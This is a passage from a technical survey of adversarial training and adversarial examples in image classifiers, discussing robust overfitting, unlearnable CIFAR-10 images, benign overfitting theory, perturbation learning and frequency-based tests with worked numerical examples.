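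Theorem 4.8 compares two teachers that are both confident on the learnable examples. The "bad" teacher also recognizes the feature v, so it is confident on the unlearnable examples too. Its student memorizes noise and has a robust test error of at least about one half, as in ordinary adversarial training. The "good" teacher doesn't respond to v, so it gives both labels equal probability on the unlearnable examples. Its student has a robust test error near zero. The bad teacher is a good classifier by itself, and its only problem as a teacher is that its confidence on the unlearnable examples comes from v, which the student can't use.

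The guarantee for the good teacher holds for a limited time, but that time is much longer than the other student takes to memorize noise. The ratio of the two times is about 1/(m·P·r³), where m is the number of filters and r is the typical starting response to a noise patch. For example, with m·P = 20 and r = 0.01, the ratio is 50,000.

### Unlearnable images in CIFAR-10

To look for unlearnable examples in real data, Lee and Chung trained 60 models of each of four architectures on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. Four of the methods were distillation from different teachers. For each architecture, they counted the training images that all 60 models got wrong and those that all 60 got right, at the epoch of best robust accuracy.

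| Architecture | All 60 wrong | All 60 right |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

If the models made independent errors, 60 of them would almost never fail on the same image, so these images have something in common. Lee and Chung argue that the smaller networks can't represent the robust features in them. As further evidence, they reconstructed images from a ResNet-18's internal representation. The reconstructions of learnable images kept their recognizable content, while those of unlearnable images turned into noise or distorted shapes.

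Larger networks may also have lower counts because they had memorized more of the training images by their best epoch. A network can classify a training image correctly without having learned a robust feature.

In a more direct experiment, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a training set of learnable images with unlearnable ones. With PGD training or a confident teacher, a ResNet-18's robust overfitting worsened as the share of unlearnable images grew. With an uncertain teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable even at 20%, and robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, as expected if the student leaves some images unfitted.

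They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods on CIFAR-10. The table gives the averages. Entropy measures how uncertain the teacher is on the unlearnable images, and its maximum for ten classes is about 2.3.

| | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Student's clean test accuracy | 84.33% | 85.10% |
| Student's robust test accuracy (AutoAttack) | 40.68% | 50.59% |
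| Fall in robust test accuracy from its peak (points) | 7.23 | 0.53 |
| Robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy (points) | 53.20 | 28.13 |

The uncertain teacher almost eliminates the drop in robustness late in training, but a 28-point gap between training and test remains. Memorizing unlearnable images may explain that drop but not the rest of the gap.

The two teachers also differ in architecture and training, and a teacher that is uncertain on hard images may give softer probabilities on all images. Either difference could affect the student. Using a single teacher and softening its probabilities only on the unlearnable images would isolate the effect. Across a larger collection of public models, the student's robust accuracy rose with the teacher's entropy on these images and fell with the teacher's own robust accuracy. These correlations support the theory but don't show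 causation.

### When memorization is harmless

Several results extend benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels without losing accuracy on new inputs, to adversarial training.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (2021) studies inputs of the form y·μ + noise, where y is the label, μ is the signal and the noise is independent across d coordinates. A small constant share of the labels is wrong. Chen, Cao and Gu prove that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still have nearly the lowest possible robust test error. The result requires a moderate perturbation radius and a d much larger than both N² and N·‖μ‖², where N is the number of training examples.

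Suppose there are 50 training examples in a million dimensions, and five of them are mislabeled. The noise has standard deviation 1 per coordinate, and ‖μ‖ is about 45. Each noise vector has length about 1,000, and the noise vectors are almost perpendicular. The classifier can therefore fit each example's label using that example's noise, with little effect on its output for any other input.

With ℓ2 attacks, adversarial training converges to the maximum-margin classifier. A calculation for this example, which is not in the paper, gives the following distances from the decision boundary:

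- about 146 for the training inputs, all on the side of their given label;
- about 11 for a typical new input, on the correct side;
- about 45 for a typical new input if the classifier used only μ.

At a radius of 5, the trained classifier shows benign overfitting. The memorization is harmless because nearly every new input is still safe. At a radius of 20, the same classifier shows CGRO. Every training input is safe, and the classifier still classifies new inputs correctly without an attack, but it fails on almost all of them under attack. A classifier that used only μ would have withstood this attack.

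Chen and colleagues used very small radii in their experiments. In their main ℓ2 simulations the radius was 0.1, which at d = 200 is only about 2% of the signal norm when ‖μ‖ = d^0.3. They trained on 50 examples with 10% label noise and reached zero training error every time. When ‖μ‖ grew as d^0.3 or d^0.4, robust test error fell towards the 10% minimum as d increased. When ‖μ‖ grew only as d^0.2, the error first fell and then rose. This fits their theory, which requires ‖μ‖ to grow faster than d^0.25.

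Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024) extended the result to two-layer networks in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. Under an assumption about the data distribution, an adversarially trained network that fits its noisy training set has near-optimal robust test error. According to Zhang and colleagues, who later studied transformers, this holds for both smooth and non-smooth activations.

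### Signal, sample size and the limit on the radius

The transformer theorem by Zhang and colleagues has a condition on N·SNR² as well as on the radius. In a roughly linear model, N·SNR² measures how much the signal contributes to fitting a training example, relative to the example's own noise. The signal, which all examples of a class share, contributes in proportion to N·‖μ‖², and the noise contributes in proportion to its squared length. When N·SNR² is large, the model fits its training set mainly through the signal.

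The condition depends on which of the theorem's two ranges the radius falls in:

- For radii small enough that training stays close to its path on clean inputs, N·SNR² must be at least of constant order.
- For larger radii, up to order ‖μ‖, N·SNR² must be at least of order 1 divided by the target training loss, and training takes M times as long, where M is the number of patches.

For a target loss of 0.01, the second condition requires N·SNR² to be about 100, up to a constant.

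In the linear example above, N·SNR² is only 0.1, and Chen and colleagues' conditions always keep it small. Their classifier memorizes because it has to fit wrong labels. The transformer theorem requires a large N·SNR², and its data contain no wrong labels, so the model can fit the training set using the signal alone. Both papers call their result benign overfitting, but the transformer theorem doesn't show that heavy memorization is harmless.

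Zhang and colleagues also prove that once the radius reaches ‖μ‖, every classifier has a robust test error of at least 0.25, because an attacker can erase the signal completely. The two class signals are perpendicular, so a radius of about 0.71‖μ‖ already forces a robust test error of at least one half, by the same midpoint argument as for the 2025 data. The theorem's "order ‖μ‖" must therefore include a constant below 0.71, although they describe their range of radii as almost tight.

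The synthetic experiments used 2 to 22 training examples with SNRs from 0.16 to 16. A curve of constant N·SNR² separated high from low test accuracy, as the theory predicts. The base radius was 5% of the signal norm. Like the simulations by Chen and colleagues, these experiments provide little evidence about what happens when an attack removes most of the signal.

### When fitting noisy labels makes a model fragile

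Hou and colleagues' result on noisy labels in kernel regression has a parallel in linear regression. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, by Hao and Zhang, studies linear models with standard training, using the shortest weight vector that fits the training labels exactly. As the training set grows, this model's clean error goes to zero, but its error under an attack of any fixed radius grows without limit.

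Suppose one direction of the input has variance 1 and determines the label with a slope of 1. A million other directions have tiny variances that add up to 1. The model trains on 1,000 examples whose labels include noise of standard deviation 0.5. It fits this noise by putting small weights on the million directions, and these weights form a vector of length about 16. They change the prediction on a typical new input by only about 0.016. But an attacker who can move the input by a distance of 0.1 can align the perturbation with this vector and change the prediction by about 1.6, whereas the true function would change by at most 0.1.

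In general, the squared length of the weights is at least of order N·σ²/S, where σ² is the variance of the label noise and S is the total variance of the weak directions. This ratio is 250 in this example. In the example for Chen and colleagues, where N is 50 and S is a million, it would be 0.00005 for label noise of variance 1.

To reconcile the two results, Hao and Zhang write that the earlier one holds when label noise is low. "Low" here means low relative to S/N. Chen and colleagues allow a constant share of wrong labels, but their inputs are so noisy that the model can fit wrong labels with very small weights. Hao and Zhang note that without label noise, the model is a projection of the true function and remains robust.

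Their results cover ridge regression, which penalizes the squared length of the weights. They treat it as a variant of adversarial training, which they don't analyze directly. Under further conditions on the data, they prove that no penalty strength gives low adversarial error while letting clean error fall as fast as it does without a penalty. Clean error might still go to zero, but more slowly.

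*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) supports the comparison with ridge regression. It shows that adversarial training with squared loss behaves, up to constant factors, like standard training with an ℓ2 penalty that adapts during training. If training converges, it ends at a ridge regression solution. But each step in the analysis uses a new example, so there is no fixed training set to memorize.

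*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) found mislabeled images in MNIST and CIFAR and identified fitting their wrong labels as one cause of adversarial vulnerability in image classifiers. Robustly trained models left some of these images unfitted. However, removing the wrong labels was not enough to make a model robust. According to *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022), the labeling errors people naturally make harm robustness less than uniformly random ones.

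Some of the images that all 60 models got wrong may be mislabeled. A mislabeled image would produce the same persistent gradient as an unlearnable one, since the features the network has learned point to a different class. The two would need different remedies, because a larger network could learn a missing feature but could fit a wrong label only by memorizing it.

### What decides the outcome, and how to test it

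Whether adversarial training generalizes or memorizes depends mainly on whether the network can fit the attacked training examples through a signal they share. It can't do this if the attack removes too much of the signal, if some examples contain a feature the network can't use, or if some examples are mislabeled. The type of model doesn't decide the outcome. Linear classifiers, two-layer networks and transformers can all generalize under suitable conditions, and two-layer networks can also memorize under other conditions.

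Memorization then does harm only if the attacker can exploit it. In the linear example, the attacker can do so if the radius exceeds 11, the distance that memorization leaves. In the regression example, the attacker gains so much because the noise directions are weak compared with the radius.

An experiment on synthetic data could distinguish Li and Li's explanation from Lee and Chung's by training the same network at radii from 0.1α to 0.99α, with and without unlearnable examples. If the loss of signal causes the failure, robust test error should rise sharply near α even without unlearnable examples, and a larger training set should move that rise to a higher radius. If unlearnable examples cause the failure, the error should already be high at moderate radii and drop without them.

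Testing each network with two attacks, one confined to the signal patch and one that can also change the noise patches, would identify the mechanism. The first attack should be enough in Li and Li's case, but in Lee and Chung's case the attacker should also need to change the noise patches. Repeating the training with an attack on all patches would show whether either kind of memorization still occurs when networks are trained as they are in practice.

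On CIFAR-10, the corresponding experiment would train a ResNet-18 at several radii, using only the 21,899 images that all 60 models classified correctly. A random subset of the same size would serve as a control, because a smaller training set alone can increase overfitting. If robustness no longer falls late in training at any radius, the unlearnable images probably caused the original fall. If it falls only at larger radii, the loss of signal is a better explanation.

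A second version would keep all the images but label the unlearnable ones with equal probabilities for all ten classes. This would remove most of the persistent gradient without using a teacher, so the other differences between the two teachers that Lee and Chung compared would not affect the result.

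## Why training on mislabeled adversarial examples works

In perturbation learning, a new network trains only on adversarial examples, each given the label the attack aimed for. These labels look wrong to a person, but the network can still learn to classify ordinary images. This is the main evidence that attacks exploit patterns that predict the label on new images, rather than quirks of one network. Two theories explain part of this success, but neither shows that the data contain a separate class of weak features.

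### The experiment

Ilyas and colleagues proceeded in four steps:

1. Train a standard network on the original images.
2. Pick a target class for each training image and perturb the image slightly so that the network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these examples alone, then test it on unperturbed images with their correct labels.

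In the new training set, a photograph of a frog that has been nudged towards "horse" is labeled "horse". The target classes can be random, or they can follow a fixed rule, such as "horse" for every frog. The table gives accuracy on clean test images. Restricted ImageNet is a simplified version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
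| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Fixed targets give lower accuracy but stronger evidence, because with random targets an attack can leak a little of a robust feature into the training set. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. With random targets, the feature is unrelated to the assigned label before the attack. If the attack shifts it by 0.1 towards the target, its average product with that label becomes 0.1, and a network can learn from that. With fixed targets, where every cat is relabeled "dog" and every dog "cat", the same shift gives an average product of −0.9, so a network that learned from the feature would mistake cats for dogs and dogs for cats.

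*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured the leak on CIFAR-10 by training a linear classifier on only ten robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy with random targets and 6.81% with fixed ones, compared with 10% for guessing. Robust features can therefore explain a good part of the 63.3% accuracy with random targets, but none of the 43.7% with fixed ones.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the fixed-target set. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples, as one would expect if they pick up the same patterns.

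### A perturbation as a sum of training inputs

The first theory comes from Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*. They study two classes and a network with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU neurons, which have slope 1 for positive inputs and a smaller slope γ for negative ones. They rely on an earlier theorem about such networks. If the training inputs are nearly orthogonal and gradient flow runs without limit, the network's prediction has the same sign as

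f(z) = Σ λₙ · yₙ · ⟨xₙ, z⟩,

where the weights λₙ are positive. The network in effect compares a new input z with every training input xₙ and counts each comparison towards that input's class yₙ.

The best ℓ2 attack on this boundary follows directly. To push an input towards the target label tₙ, the attacker adds

ε · tₙ · u, where u = Σ λₖyₖxₖ / ‖Σ λₖyₖxₖ‖.

The direction u is a weighted sum of all the training inputs, each multiplied by its *correct* label. It contains the information the first network used to separate the classes, though it may look like noise. When the second network trains on the perturbed input with label tₙ, the label multiplies the perturbation again. Since tₙ² = 1, every perturbation pushes the second network in the same direction, ε·u.

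Three orthogonal points are enough to show the whole process. The following example is not in the paper.

| Original point | Correct label | Perturbed point | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | +1 | (3.3, −6.7, 6.7) | −1 |
| (0, 10, 0) | +1 | (−6.7, 3.3, 6.7) | −1 |
| (0, 0, 10) | −1 | (6.7, 6.7, 3.3) | +1 |

The first network predicts the sign of z₁ + z₂ − z₃, and each point lies 5.8 from its boundary. An attack with ε = 11.5 moves each point straight through the boundary to the same distance on the other side. This is a reflection, so the perturbed points still have length 10 and are still orthogonal, and the earlier theorem applies to them. The sum of the perturbed points, each multiplied by its new label, is (10, 10, −10). The second network, trained only on mislabeled points, therefore has the same boundary as the first and classifies all three original points correctly.

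The sum consists of (−10, −10, 10) from the mislabeled originals and (20, 20, −20) from the perturbations. If the three points keep equal weights at other radii, the perturbations outweigh the originals once ε exceeds 5.8, the same radius at which the attack starts to fool the first network.

The perturbation in this example is longer than the input only because there are so few points. The distance to the boundary follows the same R/√k rule as for averaged cluster centers, so with 10,000 orthogonal inputs it is 1% of their length.

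### When the new boundary matches the old one

Theorem 4.1 gives the same two parts in general. Up to a positive factor, the second network predicts the sign of

Σ λ′ₙtₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩ / Σ λ′ₙ + ε · f(z) / ‖Σ λₙyₙxₙ‖,

where λ′ₙ are its own weights. The first part comes from the mislabeled images, and the second always has the sign of the original prediction.

Theorem 4.2 covers random targets, where the labels in the first part mostly cancel. For an input that slightly resembles many training inputs, the first part is at most of order d/N and the second is of order d/√N. With enough examples, the two networks agree with probability at least 99.99%. They can disagree on an input that closely resembles a few training inputs and barely resembles the rest, because the wrong labels of those few then matter. The theorem also assumes that the comparisons in f(z) don't largely cancel.

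With only two classes, a random target is the correct label half the time. The theorem therefore covers labels that carry no information, rather than labels that are all wrong. Kumano and colleagues discuss that case only in an appendix, under a further assumption.

One limitation the paper lists is that ε can be at most of order √(d/N), while practical attacks use radii of order √d. The constants make this bound stricter. For a large number of exactly orthogonal inputs of equal length, the condition in Theorem 4.1 limits ε to less than 1% of the distance to the boundary, which is too small for the attack to change the first network's prediction on any training input. The three-point example avoids this limit only because its perturbed points happen to be exactly orthogonal.

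### Experiments with images and with noise

The same paper tests perturbation learning on three image datasets with ten classes each. In these tests, random targets always differ from the correct label. The last column gives results for perturbations added to random noise instead of images, so the second network is never trained on a real image.

| Dataset | ℓ2, random | ℓ2, fixed | ℓ∞, random | ℓ∞, fixed | ℓ2, on noise |
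|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 89.1% | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 61.4% | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 77.2% | 51.5% | 10.2% |

Even when the perturbations changed only a few pixels, training with random targets gave 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on perturbed noise could partly classify handwritten digits and clothing, but not CIFAR-10 photographs. Kumano and colleagues suggest this may be because noise and natural images are too different.

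Their Theorem 4.4, which covers noise, is stronger than their theorem for images. If there are at least as many noise examples as original training inputs, and the dimension exceeds the square of the number of noise examples, the two networks agree on any given input with high probability. In a synthetic test with 10,000 noise examples, the second network's accuracy on the first network's training data rose from 63% in 100 dimensions to 99% in 10,000. Training it on noise without perturbations gave about 50%.

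In that synthetic test, the original training data were random noise with random labels. No pattern in such data predicts the label of a new input, so the first network could only memorize the labels. The second network recovered those labels from the perturbations. Perturbations can therefore transmit what the first network learned, whether or not it generalizes.

### Wide networks and any data distribution

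The same authors removed the orthogonality assumption in a second paper. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, allow any training data, a perturbation of any size, any training time, and ReLU or leaky ReLU neurons with biases. The attack is a single gradient step on the network itself. In return, the network must be very wide. For a loss that is linear in the output, the number of neurons must exceed

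d² · (T₁ + T₂)²,

up to logarithmic factors, where T₁ and T₂ are the two networks' training times. For MNIST, d² alone is about 615,000.

This width puts the analysis in the lazy regime, as the paper states, so almost every neuron stays active on the same inputs as at the start of training. The first theory doesn't depend on the lazy regime and holds for any width.

Theorem 3.3 gives the direction of the perturbation for an input x as

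(T₁/N) · Σ yₖ · Φ(x, xₖ) · xₖ + a remainder.

For a ReLU network, Φ(x, xₖ) is the share of random neurons that are active on both inputs. The perturbation is again a sum of training inputs with their correct labels, but the inputs most similar to x have the most weight. The sum can have length of order T₁√d, while the remainder stays of order 1 up to logarithmic factors. Longer training and more dimensions therefore make the class information larger relative to the remainder.

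Theorem 3.4 concerns a second network that trains on the perturbations alone, without the images, and with random targets. It agrees with the first network on an input z if three conditions hold:

- The main term of the first network's output at z is larger than order 1 + 1/T₁.
- The main term for the second network is larger than order 1/T₁ + (√d/ε) · (1/T₂ + 1/√N).
- The two main terms have the same sign.

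Both main terms can grow in proportion to d, while the thresholds stay fixed if ε grows as √d, so a higher dimension helps in that case. A larger radius or a larger training set lowers only part of the second threshold. Theorem 3.5 covers training on the perturbed images. The mislabeled images then add an error of order d/√N, so the second network needs more examples.

The theorem holds for any data distribution, but it doesn't guarantee that many inputs meet its conditions. The third condition is the hardest to interpret, because the first network weights each training input by its similarity to z, whereas the perturbations were computed from similarity to other images. Kumano and colleagues show that the signs agree if z correlates consistently positively with the inputs of one class and negatively with those of the other.

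A small example, again not from the paper, shows how the conditions can fail. Suppose class +1 sits at a and −a, and class −1 at b and −b, with a and b orthogonal and of equal length. At a, the attack adds a multiple of a to reach +1 and subtracts it to reach −1. At −a, the signs are reversed. The perturbation +a therefore appears equally often with both labels, so a network can't learn the classes from the perturbations alone. If the images are included, a longer copy of a has label +1 and a shorter copy has label −1, and a network can learn to tell these apart.

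In the experiments, the two classes were Gaussian clouds, two MNIST digits, or two kinds of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. On the shifted Gaussian data, the two networks' predictions grew closer as the dimension increased. About 100 neurons were enough, far fewer than the theorem requires. Kumano and colleagues note that their framework covers only low-level features, meaning the training inputs themselves, while deep networks also learn higher-level ones.

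### Learning features or copying a network

Both theories prove that the second network imitates the first. Eric Wallace had suggested this in 2019, describing the effect as a form of distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the second network can't be copying weights, because the experiment works even when the two networks have different architectures. They argued that if it copies features instead, those features must generalize, or accuracy on new images would be poor, and that this is their own hypothesis.

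This reply holds for the image experiments, which measure accuracy on fresh test images, but not for the synthetic test above, where the second network scored 99% by recovering memorized labels. So agreement between the two networks is not enough to show that a feature predicts the label in the data.

An experiment in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) separates the two parts of the boundary in Theorem 4.1. The attack perturbed cat images towards "frog" and frog images towards "truck", and training used these target labels. When the researchers removed all the cat images from the training set, the trained network still recognized clean cats, which it could have learned only from perturbations on other images. But it tended to label clean frogs as trucks. Without the cat images, no training example had the label "frog", and the network had learned from the frog images to label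 frogs as trucks.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Some adversarial examples don't carry features that another network can use. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built such examples by changing the attack's objective so that each step pushed the image towards the target class for one network while keeping it in its correct class for ten others, trained from different random weights. The table compares the result with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, using fixed targets. "Transfer" is how often a freshly trained network also gives the target label.

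| Attack | Transfer | Accuracy after perturbation learning | Agreement with the shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last column shows how often the second network gives a clean test image the wrong label that the rule assigns to the image's class. After the non-transferring attack, the network learned from the visible content of the images and classified most frog images as horses.

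Nakkiran also showed that fragility can arise without any non-robust feature. The inputs were all-black or all-white images with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A classifier can withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.9 on this task. A network trained until it fit 99.9% of the labels failed on almost every test image under perturbations of 0.01, but stopping after one epoch produced a robust network.

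Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results, but replied that removing bugs won't eliminate adversarial examples as long as some of them come from features. They also pointed out that models learned nothing useful from the examples that failed to transfer, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features.

The share of each kind depends on the radius. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked one network and measured how much the perturbation changed the average output of four others with the same architecture and training. On their scale, 0 means no change, and 1 means a change as large as the usual difference in output between clean images of the two classes. They call examples near 0 "adversarial bugs". The table gives the share of successful PGD examples on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1.

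| ℓ∞ radius | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

At the usual radius of 8/255, nearly every attack on the standard network changed a feature that the other networks also used. Changing such a feature took an average perturbation of about 0.013 per pixel value for a standard network and 0.051 for an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training thus made the shared features about four times harder to change, and also gave some protection against bugs at small radii.

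Crawford and colleagues also repeated the perturbation-learning experiment. They obtained 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed targets, but only 11.3% and 7.8%, respectively, when the examples didn't transfer. Their measure treats transfer as a sign of a real feature, but it isn't always one. Tsilivis and Kempe found that two wide networks can share a vulnerability even when training barely changes their weights.

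### Explanations from geometry and from a toy model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, explain perturbation learning without appealing to robust or non-robust features. They observe that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface, and argue that training first pulls the decision boundary close to this surface, then bends it into shallow dimples that pass just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. An attack moves an image a short distance off the surface and across the boundary.

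Suppose all clean images have height 0, and the first network's boundary runs at height −ε under cats and +ε over guacamoles. The attack moves cats down to −2ε and labels them guacamoles, and moves guacamoles up to +2ε and labels them cats. If the second network also places its boundary a distance ε from its training points, that boundary must pass above the lowered cats at −ε and below the raised guacamoles at +ε. This is the same as the first network's boundary, so the second network classifies clean cats as cats.

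The height alone predicts nothing on clean images, because they all lie on the surface. So perturbation learning could succeed even if the perturbation contained no pattern that occurs in natural images. But the argument assumes that the distance ε is the same for the second network, which the schematic account doesn't prove. Shamir and colleagues say the account doesn't necessarily contradict the feature-based explanation.

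Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, studied adversarial training rather than perturbation learning, using radii so large that the perturbed data are in effect mislabeled. In one dimension, the two classes have means μ and −μ, and any positive weight gives the best possible classifier. With a linear loss, each step changes the weight on average by the learning rate times μ − ε if the weight is positive, and by the learning rate times μ + ε if it is negative. When ε exceeds μ, the weight keeps crossing zero, but it spends more time above zero because the upward steps are larger. With μ = 1 and ε = 20, Hayes measured 84.06% accuracy, compared with a maximum of 84.13%.

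This success depends partly on when training stops. The weight has no long-run drift only if it is positive at a fraction (ε + μ)/(2ε) of the steps, which is 52.5% here. At the other steps, every prediction is reversed. Hayes found no such effect for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 and advised caution in drawing conclusions from simple models. The example shows that a model can learn from seemingly mislabeled data even when the perturbations carry no useful feature.

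### What the result says about features in the data

The fixed-target experiments show that ordinary attacks change features that people don't notice but that predict the label on new images. Random targets alone would be weaker evidence because of the leak that Goh measured. Neither version shows that these features cause all adversarial examples or are useful for other purposes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tests whether networks can learn good general representations from non-robust features alone. *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarizes that paper's conclusion as saying that these features help only under supervised training. It also identifies clean test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the network on these images without any attack.

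*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training removes non-robust features because they interfere heavily with other features and because an attack can flip them, which raises the loss.

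Crawford and colleagues also weaken the related evidence from images rebuilt to contain only robust features. Standard training on these images gave 42.2% robust accuracy at radius 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Most successful attacks at 8/255 again transferred to similar networks, so they conclude that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features.

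Li and Li's two-feature model and feature averaging both predict that perturbation learning works, so its success isn't evidence for one over the other. In Li and Li's numerical example, the attack can replace the weak feature in fifteen patches with another class's, at strength 1.2. The sum that drives learning is then 15 × 1.2³ ≈ 26 for the weak feature, which belongs to the class named by the new label, and 8 for the strong feature, which belongs to a different class. The second network therefore learns the weak feature first and classifies clean inputs correctly.

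Under averaging, if k cluster centers of length R replace the three points in the earlier example, perturbation learning succeeds for radii above about R/√k, even though every center is a robust feature. Only the signed sum of the centers is fragile, and it counts as a non-robust feature under Ilyas and colleagues' definition. The experiment can therefore detect a fragile function that generalizes, but it can't show whether that function comes from weak patterns in the images or from the way the network combines strong ones.

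## Whether real images have the assumed structure

Perturbation learning leaves open whether real images contain the weak patterns that the 2024 two-feature model assumes. Li and Li compare the model's strong, sparse features with object parts such as a cat's ears, and its weak, dense ones with textures. This comparison makes four claims that can be checked separately:

- Strength: the visible parts stand out far more than the fine patterns.
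- Density: the fine patterns fill so many patches that together they affect training more than the visible parts do.
- Fragility: a perturbation of the usual size can erase the fine patterns but not the visible parts.
- Order: standard training learns the fine patterns first, then almost stops.

A rough calculation suggests that the first two claims are hard to satisfy together on CIFAR-10. In the model, inputs from different classes differ by about α in the ℓ∞ norm. The closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes are 0.212 apart, so α is at least about 0.212. The weak feature's strength β must be below the usual radius of 0.031, which makes α at least 6.8 times β. With a cubic activation, the density condition then requires more than 300 weak patches for every strong one. A filter that scans every position of a 32 × 32 image covers 1,024 patches, so at most three of them could be strong,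 but an ear five pixels across covers about 25 positions. An ordinary ReLU would need only about seven weak patches per strong one, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Pixel distances may also matter less in the later layers of a deep network.

### Images rebuilt from trained networks

Li and Li tested their account on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Much as Ilyas and colleagues had done, they rebuilt each image X by solving

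min over X̂ of ‖G(X̂) − G(X)‖₂,

where G(X) is the internal representation of X in a trained network. When G came from a network with standard training, they called the rebuilt images the non-robust dataset. When G came from an adversarially trained network, they called them the robust dataset.

They then ran standard and adversarial training and tracked accuracy on both rebuilt datasets throughout, which they call feature learning accuracy. On synthetic data, this is the accuracy with the other feature set to zero. They used a ResNet18 and a perturbation radius of 0.3 for MNIST, and a WideResNet-34-10 and a radius of 8/255 for the other two datasets.

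The curves had the same pattern on all three datasets. Under standard training, the networks mainly learned the non-robust features. Adversarial training limited accuracy on the non-robust dataset and raised it on the robust one.

This result is partly circular, because the two datasets differ only in the kind of network used to build them. The curves show that a network with standard training recognizes the patterns another such network responds to, and that the same is true of adversarially trained networks. They don't show that either kind of pattern is weak, strong, dense or sparse in the original images.

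Feature averaging could produce the same curves without any weak features. Suppose the data form 100 orthogonal clusters, and a standard network responds only to the signed sum of their centers. The smallest input that gives the same response as a real one contains every center at 1% of its normal strength, with signs that match the label. Another standard network would classify this input correctly, but a network that detects each center separately and ignores weak responses would detect none of them. Li and Li's procedure would put this input in the non-robust dataset, although every center is a robust feature.

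The experiment is still informative, because separately trained networks could have learned unrelated patterns. But testing whether photographs have the assumed structure requires defining features by a property of the image itself, before training any network. Researchers have mostly used frequency and texture.

### How a Fourier filtering test works

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad, gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail. In natural images the low frequencies are much stronger. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes et al., 2019) shows this for CIFAR-10. There are also few low frequencies, since only 49 of the 1,024 frequency components of a 32 × 32 image lie within a distance of 4 from the center of the spectrum. Low frequencies are therefore a natural candidate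 for the strong, sparse features, and high frequencies for the weak, dense ones.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, tested which frequencies an attack relies on:

1. Attack each test image, for example with 20 steps of PGD at radius 8/255.
2. Apply the Fourier transform to the clean image and to the attacked one.
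3. Keep the components within a chosen distance of the lowest frequency, and set the rest to zero.
4. Transform both images back and classify them.
5. Repeat with a larger distance, so that more fine detail returns each time.

For example, a row of four pixels with values (5, 3, 5, 3) consists of an average of 4 plus an alternating pattern of ±1. An attack that adds (−2, 2, −2, 2) gives (3, 5, 3, 5), which reverses the alternating pattern. If the filter keeps only the average, both rows become (4, 4, 4, 4). This removes the attack, but also any information in the alternating pattern.

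For standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked images first rose to about 40% as detail returned, then fell to zero, while accuracy on clean images kept rising. The two accuracies were almost the same at low frequencies, so the attack worked mainly through middle and high frequencies. Against vision transformers, the attack was already effective at low and middle frequencies. Since the dataset was the same, the frequencies an attack exploits depend partly on the network.

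The test shows where an unrestricted attack makes its effective changes. It can't show that the network is safe at other frequencies, because an attacker limited to low frequencies might find different perturbations that also work.

### Fragile frequencies depend on the dataset

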